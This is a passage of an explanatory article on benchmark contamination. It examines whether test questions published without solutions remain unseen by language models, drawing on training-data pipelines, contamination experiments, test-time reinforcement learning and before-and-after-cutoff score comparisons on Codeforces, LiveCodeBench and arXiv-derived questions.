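# Arguing that a benchmark is unseen by training data when its questions are public and its solutions are not

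## What it means for a test question to be unseen

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known or checkable answers, which researchers use to compare AI models. Its scores measure ability only if the models work the answers out. Large language models learn mostly from web text, and many benchmarks are on the web, so their training data may include all or part of a test. Researchers call it contamination when training data contain information about test items that can raise a model's score without raising its ability. Some benchmarks have public questions, but their authors withhold or encrypt the solutions, or have not yet found them. These authors often conclude that models cannot have learned the answers. Whether that follows depends on what "unseen" means, and people use the word in several ways.

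Problem 7 in an invented regional school contest is to find how many positive integers n up to 1,000 make n² + n divisible by 12. The answer is 333. Since n² + n equals n(n + 1), it is a multiple of 4 when n leaves remainder 0 or 3 on division by 4, and a multiple of 3 when n leaves remainder 0 or 2 on division by 3. Four numbers in every twelve meet both conditions. The 83 full blocks of twelve up to 996 give 332, and 999 adds one more.

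The organizers post the question on the contest site that evening. A week later they upload a results file with the line "7: 333". A teacher writes out the argument about remainders on a forum. None of them knows that a problem book from 1987 asks how many products of two consecutive positive integers, the smaller at most 1,000, are multiples of 12.

The problem statement is the text of the question as a model receives it. The number 333 is the final answer, the argument about remainders is the solution, and the results file is an answer key. If the training data include the contest page and nothing else about the problem, the model has had question-only exposure. A paired answer appears with its question or is linked to it, so that a model can learn to go from one to the other. The forum thread contains a paired answer if the teacher copied the question above the argument. The line "7: 333"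 is not a paired answer on its own. It could become one if the file and the contest page carry the same contest name, though the model would then have to use that name to connect the two documents. The 1987 book contains a semantic duplicate, which is the same content in different words. Its answer is also 333, but a search for the contest's wording will miss it.

### How a web page becomes training data

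Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so the clearest account of how such data is assembled comes from an open model. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the process in detail. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text over trillions of words. The Olmo team started with 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, running to the end of 2024. They filtered the pages using rules about length, repetition, symbols and language, which cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion. Removing copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted these by topic and quality, gave extra weight to science, mathematics and software, and repeated the best pages up to seven times.

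A forum thread that explains some of the number theory in problem 7 in full sentences would probably survive the team's filtering, perhaps in several copies. The results file probably would not, because the team dropped web documents with too few letters and PDFs with more than 20% numbers. A model can therefore be trained on an informal write-up but not on the answer key, even if the key has been public for years.

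Later stages use much less text, but more of it resembles test questions. In midtraining, a second stage of 100 billion tokens (word pieces), the team used a model from OpenAI to rewrite Reddit posts and their comments as multiple-choice questions with answers, so even a loose discussion could become a question paired with its answer. The team also generated 100 similar problems, with solutions, for each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics.

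Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. For one version of Olmo 3, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) lists 2 million prompts with responses, 260,000 preference pairs (a better and a worse response to the same prompt) and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the model attempts problems and an automatic check rewards correct results, so whoever prepares the data normally needs the answers. These sets are tiny compared with the pretraining data, but they come last, and the Olmo team cites evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. The team therefore concentrated its decontamination, the removal of training documents that match test items, on midtraining and the stage that follows it. Benchmark authors can make decontamination easier by putting a canary string, a unique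 marker that developers can filter on, in their files.

Commercial developers describe their training data only in outline. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) lists the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5 as public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, possibly along with user feedback and data from users who agreed to its use in training. Several of these sources are not public.

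Developers usually describe the age of their training data with a single date, the training cutoff, and the data are supposed to contain no documents from after it. Ai2 gives December 2024 as the cutoff for Olmo 3, but the midtraining data include a crawl of scientific and educational sites that ran until June 3, 2025. Ai2 kept under 3% of that crawl, but a contest problem posted in March 2025 could still be in the data even though it would count as later than the cutoff. Other sources stop earlier: the mathematical web pages in September 2024, the arXiv papers in April 2023, and Wikipedia in March 2023. The December date is right for the main web crawl but for little else in the training data.

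GPT-4 is a similar case to Olmo 3. Its stated cutoff is September 2021, but a footnote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mentions a small amount of more recent data in both pretraining and post-training. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users where a model becomes unreliable, not to separate training data from test data. Some cutoffs cover only pretraining. They argue that the safe bound is the model's release date, since the weights of a released version normally stay fixed.

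Models also often know less than their stated cutoffs suggest. *Dated Data* (2024) compared reported cutoffs with the dates up to which models knew a given source, and found large gaps caused by imperfect removal of duplicates and old text inside newer crawls. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found two breaks in the knowledge of Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024, although its stated cutoff was January 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page now lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, although both are June 2026. If a model knows less than its cutoff suggests, that doesn't weaken the claim that a later question is unseen, but it makes post-cutoff decay (a lower score on questions published after the cutoff than on those published before it) harder to detect.

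### Where the vocabulary comes from

The distinction between leaked questions and leaked answers goes back to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021). They searched C4, a cleaned copy of one month of Common Crawl, for test items from well-known language benchmarks. They called it input contamination when the corpus contained a test input without its label (the correct answer), and input-and-label contamination when it contained both. They considered test sets with the second kind unfit for measuring a model trained on the corpus.

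The share of test inputs they found in the corpus ranged from 1.8% to 53.6%. Both extremes came from QNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question. The lower figure is for the questions and the higher one is for the sentences. For labels, they looked at tasks in which the model has to write a text, such as a summary, and found between 1.87% and 24.88% of the target texts. They searched only for the target text, so these figures don't show whether the matching input appeared next to it, as it would have to for the corpus to contain a question paired with its answer.

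In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) distinguish three kinds of contamination. Guideline contamination means that the model was trained on the instructions given to the people who labeled the data. For the school contest, the closest equivalent would be a rule sheet stating that every answer is a whole number below 1,000. Raw text contamination means that the model was trained on the unlabeled text, and annotation contamination means that it was trained on the labels. They argue that leaked test labels invalidate an experiment completely, while leaked labels from the training portion of a benchmark invalidate only the claim that a model managed the task without practice. Raw text can also reveal labels. In one of their examples, a dataset for finding names in Wikipedia articles, links in the original pages already mark where many of the names begin and end.

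Researchers disagree about whether a question leaked without its answer is contamination. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) use the word only for leaks that give a signal about the correct label. They call training on unlabeled test inputs transductive learning, an older term, though they expect it to improve scores. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) lists a question found without its answer as a type of contamination. Under the definition used here, question-only exposure is contamination if it can raise the score without raising the ability being tested.

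### The claims inside "unseen"

Someone who calls a test set unseen may be making any of five claims.

1. The collection is new. Somebody put these thirty problems together last month. This is compilation novelty, and it is compatible with every one of the problems being decades old.
2. The questions are new. Nobody had posed them before. The contest organizers sincerely believe this about problem 7, and the 1987 book proves them wrong.
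3. The answers are absent from the training data. For a long proof or a program this is a definite claim. For a short answer it is close to meaningless, because the number 333 is all over any large collection of web text.
4. The answers are present but unpaired. The model has read "7: 333" in a results file and has nothing to connect it to.
5. No close variant is present. That excludes the 1987 wording, and also the same problem with 500 in place of 1,000. The answer to that one is 166, but its solution gives away the whole method.

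If questions are written after a model's actual training cutoff, its training data cannot contain those exact questions paired with answers. The data can still contain variants, and the line between ordinary practice and cheating is hard to draw. In a small trial, the Olmo team's imitations of MATH questions raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. Most people would call this ordinary practice because the originals came from the benchmark's training portion, but the same procedure would look like cheating if they had come from the test portion. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can still point to the right answer after a developer has deleted the exact question.

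The statement that the solutions are not public describes only what has been published. It supports one of the five claims, that the answers are absent from the training data, but is not enough to establish it. The questions are still public, and they may not be new. The final answer may have been published without the solution, or someone else may have solved the problem and posted the result. A developer may also have bought unpublished solutions in a private dataset. More recently, it has become possible for an existing model to solve a public question and for its solution to enter the next model's training as synthetic data. This matters little for questions that no model can answer, but a good deal for those that models are just beginning to answer.

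The gap runs the other way as well, since a public answer need not have reached any model. Dodge and colleagues found many benchmark files on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They took phrases from them, searched the unfiltered crawl, and found no case in which a matching page was the dataset itself. (Sainz and colleagues later cited the study as having found test sets crawled from GitHub, which its appendix contradicts.)

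Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that even a fully private test set, questions included, prevents only one of five ways a score can be inflated. If the questions were based on published case reports, for example, a model may know those reports. In another of the five, test-time exposure, a model finds the answer during the test rather than in training, for example by searching the web. No benchmark author can rule this out in advance, because it depends on the tools a model has in a given run.

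### What paired answers add to a score

A little arithmetic shows when leaked answers matter. Let a be the model's true accuracy, the share of questions it would get right by working them out. Let c be the share of items whose paired answers are in the training data, and r the chance that the model recalls such an answer when asked. Recall adds to the score only on questions the model would otherwise miss, a share of 1 − a. So:

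observed accuracy = a + c·r·(1 − a)

Suppose a = 0.6 and r = 0.5. If a tenth of the answers leaked (c = 0.1), the gain is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.02, and the model scores 62%. On a thirty-question test, that gain is less than one question. If all the answers leaked (c = 1), the gain is 0.2 and the model scores 80%.

Weaker models gain more because they would otherwise miss more questions. With every answer leaked and the same r, a model with a true accuracy of 20% scores 60%, so its distance from the first model shrinks from 40 points to 20. The gain also depends on c times r, so finding leaked pairs is not enough to determine how far a score is inflated. A search of the training data can estimate c, but r has to be estimated another way.

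The formula holds only if exposure and recall are independent of difficulty, which is doubtful. People discuss famous hard problems at length and copy easy ones from textbook to textbook. With c = 0.1 and r = 0.5 as before, the score is 65% instead of 62% if every leaked answer belongs to a question the model could not have solved. If they all belong to questions it would have solved anyway, the score stays at 60%. The formula also sets the effect of close variants and question-only exposure to zero, and only training experiments can show whether that is right.

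## What models gain from seeing questions without answers

The most direct way to measure how much a model gains from leaked questions is to add them to its training data deliberately. Researchers train one copy of a model on clean text and another on the same text with test items mixed in, then give both copies the test. If the items are added without their answers, the difference between the two scores is the effect of seeing the questions alone.

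In *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from scratch on three corpora. This version has 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The first corpus was 3.3 billion tokens of ordinary text. The second added the inputs of every test item, and the third added the inputs, the test prompts and the correct answers. They trained the model on each corpus three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores.

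SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, is scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100. The clean model scored 9.07, the model that had seen the inputs 9.78, and the model that had seen inputs and answers 11.45, so the inputs alone produced about 30% of the total gain. On SST-2, where the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the model that had seen only the inputs scored highest, at 54.9%, compared with 51.0% for the model that had seen inputs and answers and 48.3% for the clean model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this task depends mostly on understanding the sentence, and that the added prompts and labels may have acted as noise.

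The SST-2 result is probably not worth explaining. Of the 67,349 sentences in the test, 37,569 are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 55.8% and beat all three models. The wording of the prompt also affected the score more than the contamination did. Across ten prompts, the model that had seen the inputs scored from 44.5% to 57.6%. On MMLU, all three models scored about 23%, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

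The team also added up to 20 copies of the test items. Scores rose at first, started to fall at around ten copies, and at 20 copies were sometimes lower than the clean model's. Jiang and colleagues call this effect U-shaped, although they describe an upside-down U. The effect did not appear on AG News, a set of news articles to sort by topic. Contamination brought no real gain there, and scores were lowest at three copies, possibly because the ordinary text already contained the dataset.

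The models' small size limits what this result shows. A question without its answer is most likely to help a model that can work out the answer or connect the question to something it has learned, and a GPT-2 model that scores no better than guessing on MMLU can do neither. The team also trained a larger version, with 774 million parameters, but only on items with their answers.

### Questions, answers and the link between them

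Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, ran the experiment on translation with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Translation suits this because the question (a source sentence) and the answer (its reference translation) are both ordinary text, and either could appear on the web without the other. The test items came from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition. The team dropped the roughly 10% of items that their training corpus already contained, then trained each model on 325 billion tokens. They then resumed training from saved checkpoints of this clean run, with test items mixed in.

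The BLEU scores below are for the 8-billion-parameter model translating from English to German, with the test items inserted 90% of the way through training. BLEU counts word sequences shared with the reference translation and has a maximum of 100.

| Copies of each item | Clean | Source only | Target only | Both, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.95 | 31.95 | 32.11 | 34.34 |
| 10 | 30.95 | 31.57 | 33.09 | 40.64 |
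| 100 | 30.95 | 31.09 | 33.13 | 47.55 |

With ten copies, the source sentences alone add 0.62 points and the translations alone add 2.14. Seeing both adds 9.69 points, far more than the sum of 2.76, so most of the inflation comes from seeing the two together. Extra copies also matter much more when the sentences are paired. As the number of copies rises from one to 100, the paired gain grows from 3.4 points to 16.6, while the gain from source sentences alone shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1.

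English to German is one of the better cases for source-only exposure. Ten late copies of the source sentences alone lowered the score in eight of the 13 translation directions the team tested. The average change over all 13 was −0.2 points for source only, +0.5 for target only and +8.0 for pairs. Changes of a few tenths are probably noise, since the team trained each condition only once and saw scores move between neighboring checkpoints.

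To check whether training on test items had made the models better at translation in general, Kocyigit and colleagues also tested them on the 2024 edition of the competition, which they had kept out of training. Ten late copies of the paired 2023 items raised the English to German score by 9.7 points on the 2023 test and 1.9 points on the 2024 test, so about a fifth of the gain looks like real improvement. The source-only model scored slightly below the clean one on the 2024 test.

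The team also inserted the source sentences and their translations as separate documents. This inflated scores more than inserting the translations alone, but less than inserting each sentence together with its translation. The effect was larger when a sentence and its translation fell into the same batch (the group of texts a model processes in one training step), and the 8-billion-parameter model benefited more than the smaller one. In the school contest, the line "7: 333" in a results file could therefore help a large model that has also read the contest page. The team tried this with only one copy of each item.

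The near-zero source-only result may not hold for every model, for two reasons. First, larger models gain more from leaked text. The inflation from pairs averaged 2.5 times as large at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion, and Kocyigit and colleagues don't claim to know what happens above that. Second, a model needs some ability before leaked text helps it at all. The team inserted up to 100 paired copies of test items in Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese, languages they had deliberately left out of the training data, and scores stayed below 2 BLEU. A model may likewise need to be fairly good at mathematics before an unanswered problem helps it, but a translation experiment can't test that.

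### How long a leaked answer lasts

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Each copy included all 5,000 problems and their full solutions. Models trained on up to about ten copies scored close to the uncontaminated ones, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to near the maximum.

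The team then made two new versions of the problems, one with only the text reworded and one with only the numbers changed, which also changed the answers. The gain disappeared on both, and no contaminated model solved more than 0.02% of the problems in either version. The models had memorized particular texts and learned no usable mathematics from them.

This is a clean result, but the setting is extreme. The MATH test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, so 100 copies make up about a fifth of the smallest model's training data and 2% of the largest model's. The models also had almost no mathematical ability for the leaked solutions to build on. In more capable models, some of the gain can carry over to new items. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* reports that a 9-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on semantic duplicates of some items from a reasoning benchmark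 scored 12.6 points higher on the benchmark's other items than one fine-tuned on clean data.

Full solutions are hard to recall because the model has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of producing each next token correctly, it completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern when they raised the temperature, which makes each token choice more random. For their largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

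Models can memorize short answers from far fewer copies. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used seven multiple-choice benchmarks. Four copies of the questions and answers in the training data raised the accuracy of a 350-million-parameter model from 44.7% to 55.7%. A benchmark author who publishes final answers but not solutions is therefore withholding the part that is harder for models to memorize.

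Bordt and colleagues also found that the effect fades. They contaminated a 124-million-parameter model partway through training, then continued with clean text. After enough of this further training, even items the model had seen 144 times gave no measurable advantage. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment and still found a statistically significant effect at 144 copies. For OLMo-7B, an earlier and larger open model from Ai2, four copies raised accuracy by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training.

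A model may still retain something from benchmark data after its gain in score has vanished. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained four published models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters on another 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the test sets of GSM8K (school mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs) into the first 2 billion. The contaminated models pulled ahead at once, but their lead had shrunk to almost nothing by the end of the 25 billion tokens.

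They then post-trained the contaminated and clean models in the same way, using only the benchmarks' separate training questions. They tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked solutions, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several attempts at a question and favors those with above-average rewards. The lead came back with both methods. It was above 2 points in all but one of the cases they report, and reached 4 points for the smallest model.

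Each gap is weak evidence by itself. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and at 50% accuracy the paper's formula gives a margin of error of about 3.8 points for the difference between two models. The finding is credible because the gap reappeared in nearly every model and on both benchmarks. Unlike fine-tuning, GRPO also gave contaminated models an advantage on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus and HumanEval, which the paper interprets as real learning. But GSMPlus consists of edited GSM8K questions, so a model that had memorized the originals could have an advantage there too. HumanEval is a better control because it is a separate programming test.

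Other experiments gave different results on what later training does to leaked items. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's training questions. Models that had seen more than ten copies of the test set became worse at predicting the test solutions, apparently because they were forgetting them. Schaeffer and colleagues also cite *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), a study of programming tasks, as finding that paired contamination substantially affects language models tested straight after pretraining but has a limited effect if they are fine-tuned before testing. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models were larger, had seen fewer copies and could already solve many of the problems, and any of these differences might explain the conflicting results. Whatever the explanation, a developer who finds no score inflation in a pretrained model cannot assume the same of the finished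 assistant.

### Training on questions with answers the model makes itself

In all these experiments, the data either included the benchmark's own answers or left answers out. But anyone who has the questions can also produce new answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *TTRL* that a model can do this for itself. Their method, Test-Time Reinforcement Learning, trains a model on a test's questions without using the answer key.

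1. Give the model a test question and collect 64 responses, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. Extract the final answer from each response.
3. Take the most common answer as the label, whether or not it is correct.
4. Give a reward of 1 to each response that ends in this answer and 0 to the others.
5. Pick 32 of the responses and update the model with GRPO, so that the rewarded ones become more likely.
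6. Go through the whole test many times, taking a new vote each time with the updated model.

Response i receives a reward R(ŷᵢ, y) of 1 if its extracted answer ŷᵢ matches y, the most frequent of the N extracted answers, and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the average reward without access to the correct answer.

The main test was AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's specialized mathematics model, rose from 12.9% (about four problems) to 40.2% (about twelve) after 80 rounds of the procedure. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, the same model rose from 46.7% to 83.4%. When it was instead trained on MATH-500 with the real answers, as a developer with a leaked key might do, its scores rose along almost the same curve, so the answer key added little in that case.

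A model can learn from its own guesses, and most of the AIME gain could come from answering more consistently. At the start, the majority answer was correct on 37% of the problems, although a single response was correct only 12.9% of the time. A model that learned to give its initial majority answer every time would score 37%, close to the final 40.2%. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, because on another contest set a smaller model ended up more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial votes. As a model improves, the votes it learns from also become more accurate.

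Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model tries problem 7 ten times. It answers 332 twice (the count without 999), 333 once, and gives seven different wrong answers. The vote picks 332, which is wrong, but the seven scattered answers still correctly get a 0. Seven of the ten rewards are therefore right, yet the only responses that training makes more likely are the two wrong answers of 332. On AIME 2024, 92% of the rewards were right at the start, but the model was wrong so often that giving every response a 0 would have been right about 87% of the time and taught it nothing.

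Some of the improvement clearly isn't contamination, in the sense of a higher score without higher ability. When the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, the model also improved on the others. A smaller model's average response to the easiest MATH-500 problems shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624, while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the early ones probably ran out of space before reaching an answer. Learning to finish is a real but modest improvement, and the model could have learned it from any set of problems.

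The starting model may also have seen the answers. The AIME 2024 answers had been on the web for months when Alibaba released Qwen2.5-Math in September 2024, and the MATH solutions had been public since 2021. If pretraining left traces of these answers, voting and reinforcement learning could have brought them out, much as post-training did in the experiment by Kocyigit and Yildirim. The gains were less consistent in other model families. On AIME 2024, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, while a Mistral model fell from 0.8% to zero.

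The method also has limits on hard benchmarks. A small model trained separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500 gained 45 points on the easiest level and 17 on the hardest. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4 points. Later work has kept the idea and tried to make it more reliable. *TTVS* (2026) uses the same vote and the same reward, while *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that voting can amplify noise when no answer has much support. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites documented cases of training collapse and notes that there was still no formal account of when such votes can be trusted.

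A developer can pay mathematicians to answer the questions, or have a stronger model do it, instead of relying on the model's own votes. The resulting answer key may be nearly as good as the official one. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% and the developer trains it on a key that is 90% correct. The model scores 90% if it recalls every answer, and 75% if it recalls half of them and works out the rest as well as before. This can happen by accident, since public test questions can slip into any large set of web problems that a developer has a model solve.

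### Where withheld answers limit the gain

For pretraining on ordinary web text, "only the questions were public" is a fairly strong defense. The best evidence is the translation experiment, in which exposure to source sentences alone changed scores by about a point in either direction and by nothing on average. The inflation from such exposure is probably close to zero, though this is less certain for models much larger than 8 billion parameters. None of these studies pretrained a model on unanswered reasoning problems that it was able to solve, which is the case that matters most for current benchmarks.

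The argument is weaker for midtraining and post-training, where developers add their own answers. How much this inflates scores depends on how well the developer, or the best model available to it, can answer the questions. Withholding the official answers offers little protection if a strong model gets 90% of the questions right, but almost complete protection if nobody can answer them.

Benchmarks that ask for a full argument are harder to train on by majority voting than those that ask for a number. Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, such as the whole numbers in AIME. Two correct proofs of the same theorem can look entirely different, so counting identical responses will not identify a good one, and the developer would need a reliable way to check each proof.

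## Codeforces and arXiv: comparing questions from before and after a training cutoff

A question first published in June can't be in training data that ended in March, and neither can its answer. This argument is stronger than saying that nobody has published the solutions, because it still holds if someone posts a full solution the next day. Researchers use it to test a model only on questions newer than its cutoff and treat the score as uncontaminated. They also test models on questions from before and after the cutoff, and treat a lower score on the newer ones as evidence that the older questions, with or without their answers, were in the training data.

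To get a score uncontaminated by training data, researchers mainly need the right dates. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks taken from biomedical papers, tested eight models whose latest stated cutoff was June 2026, so it used only papers that first became public after that month. It dated each paper by its earliest appearance as a preprint, an online article or a printed one, and dropped 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. A contest's date is a less reliable guide to when its problems became public, since some new contests reuse old problems.

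Interpreting decay is harder, because anything else that changed between the two periods can also move the score.

### Codeforces and Project Euler

Codeforces is a website that runs programming contests. In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, Horace He reported on Twitter that the model had solved ten out of ten of the easiest Codeforces problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues expanded this observation into a large study, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, first presented at a 2023 workshop as *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation*. They collected Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and Project Euler puzzles from 2001 to 2023. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo both had a stated training cutoff of September 2021, so each site had problems from before and after it.

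Codeforces contestants submit programs, which the site runs on a set of test cases. After a contest, anyone can read the submitted programs and the test cases, so the solutions to old problems are public. The comparison used 6,693 problems from before the cutoff and 1,378 from after it. A model's score was its pass rate, the share of a problem's test cases that its program handled correctly. GPT-4's pass rate was 37% on the earlier problems and 16% on the later ones, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's was 27% and 13%.

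The newer problems could simply have been harder, so the team added a second measure. They counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories, as a rough guide to how often it would appear in training data. They then fitted this equation on each side of the cutoff:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ · log(difficulty) + β₂ · log(GitHub mentions)

Here p is the chance of passing a test case, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The odds ratio e^β₂ is the factor by which the odds change when the log of the GitHub count rises by one, or when mentions increase about 2.7 times. A ratio of 1 means that mentions make no difference. If models had learned from GitHub, the ratio should be above 1 before the cutoff and equal to 1 after it. If popular problems were merely easier, it should be above 1 in both periods.

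| Site and model | Odds ratio before cutoff (95% interval) | Odds ratio after cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces, GPT-4 | 1.044 (1.038–1.050) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| Codeforces, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.023 (1.017–1.030) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| Project Euler, GPT-4 | 1.476 (1.127–1.947) | no estimate possible |
| Project Euler, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.274 (0.954–1.714) | no estimate possible |

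GPT-4's results on Codeforces fit the contamination pattern. For GPT-3.5 Turbo the two intervals overlap, and Roberts and colleagues suggest that its later fine-tuning may have included newer problems. GitHub mentions have a small effect in both models. When a problem has ten times as many mentions, GPT-4's odds of passing rise by about 10%, which would take its pass rate from 37% to about 39%. The mentions are therefore a sign of some leakage, but they account for little of the 21-point fall.

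The intervals are also too narrow, because the regression treats each test case as a separate trial. A problem can have hundreds of test cases, and a faulty program usually fails many of them together. The team also gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title. In both periods, the models did no better on problems with more GitHub mentions, which is some evidence against simple memorization.

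The team tested whether the mix of difficulty had changed at the cutoff and reported no significant difference (p = 0.995). But they ran the chi-squared test, which compares two distributions, on shares instead of counts. The statistic should grow with the number of problems, and leaving that number out makes almost any difference look negligible. If the shares add up to 1, multiplying the reported value of 0.073 by 1,378 problems gives about 100, well above the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level. So the mix of difficulty probably did change. Because the regression adjusts for difficulty, that change matters less for the GitHub result than for the raw fall from 37% to 16%.

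Project Euler is closer to a benchmark with withheld solutions. Each puzzle has a single answer, usually a number, which most people find by writing a program. The site checks answers privately, publishes no solutions, and asks its members not to publish theirs. Even so, users had published answers in a GitHub repository, which Roberts and colleagues used as their answer key. In September 2023, the repository covered all but a few recent puzzles up to number 845.

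The team asked the models for the answer alone, without letting them write a program. That makes many puzzles very hard to work out, but their answers are no harder to recall. For GPT-4, ten times as many mentions of a puzzle multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5, a far stronger effect than on Codeforces. This agrees with the training experiments, where it took far fewer copies for models to memorize a short answer than a full solution.

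None of the models solved any of the 73 Project Euler puzzles from after the cutoff, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. The regression can't be fitted without any successes, so these results don't show whether the link to GitHub disappeared at the cutoff. The evidence from Project Euler is the strong link before the cutoff and the models' complete failure after it.

### Dated programming problems in LiveCodeBench

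*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) labels each problem with the date of its contest, so researchers can test a model only on problems from after its training cutoff. If a developer hasn't published a cutoff, the paper uses the model's release date. The version it describes contained 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, nearly all from LeetCode (235) and AtCoder (267).

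Several models did worse on newer LeetCode problems. DeepSeek released its 33-billion-parameter coding model in September 2023. The base version solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September. GPT-4o scored lower on problems published after its training cutoff in autumn 2023. Mistral's coding model, Codestral, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of those published from February on.

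AtCoder scores stayed roughly level over the same months, so a general loss of skill on newer problems would not explain the LeetCode drop. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro and the Claude 3 models showed no drop of that size on LeetCode, which suggests that harder contests were not the cause. Both observations are consistent with leaked LeetCode problems. However, Claude 3's cutoff of August 2023 also fell within this period, and its score didn't visibly change there. Either its training data contained few of the problems or the effect was too small to see.

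Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, turned this comparison between models into a formal test. By then LiveCodeBench had 1,055 problems. They compared a target model with a group of baseline models whose cutoffs were in 2025, and took the problems from 160 days on either side of a chosen date:

jump = (target − baseline) before the date − (target − baseline) after the date

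If the problems become harder at that date, both scores fall and the jump stays small, whereas losing the benefit of leaked answers lowers only the target model's score. The jump was 9.0 points for GPT-4o at its October 2023 cutoff and 9.5 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at its April 2024 cutoff. Zhang and Stadie also ran a date-permutation test, which shuffles the dates among the problems many times and counts how often chance alone produces a jump at least as large. The p-values were 0.023 for GPT-4o and 0.017 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about one shuffle in 50.

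They repeated the calculation at five other dates for each model, and none of those jumps was significant. One of them, 12.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in December 2024, was larger than either main result, but few problems remain after that date and the interval is about five times as wide as the others. Subtracting a baseline doesn't remove every effect of difficulty, because harder problems may lower a weaker model's score more. But there is no obvious reason for that to happen at each model's own cutoff, so the main results are good evidence that some LiveCodeBench problems leaked. The estimated effect is much smaller than the raw 21-point drop for GPT-4 on Codeforces.

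### Questions written from arXiv papers

Research papers should show the same pattern, since they are dated, public and common in training data. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues (2025), in *RealMath*, built a benchmark from papers on arXiv, where most mathematicians post their work before publication. A language model picked out theorems with a single exact answer and rewrote them as questions. For example, a theorem that gives a formula for the number of triangles in a certain family of graphs becomes a request for that formula. More than 9,000 mathematics papers yielded only 633 questions.

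They then compared questions from 2022 papers with questions from papers posted around the start of 2025. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had training cutoffs between those dates, and all three did better on the newer questions. Zhang, Petrui and colleagues suggest that the models knew current topics better because they had trained on a lot of mathematics from shortly before their cutoffs. The researchers think it unlikely that mathematics had become easier.

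Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) studied this puzzle on a larger scale in *Test of Time*. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 through June 2025. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote questions that need more than five steps of reasoning, another model removed trivial ones and duplicates, and people rejected 47 of the remaining 1,690, leaving 1,643 questions spread about evenly over the 26 months. The team tested eight models from four families, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025.

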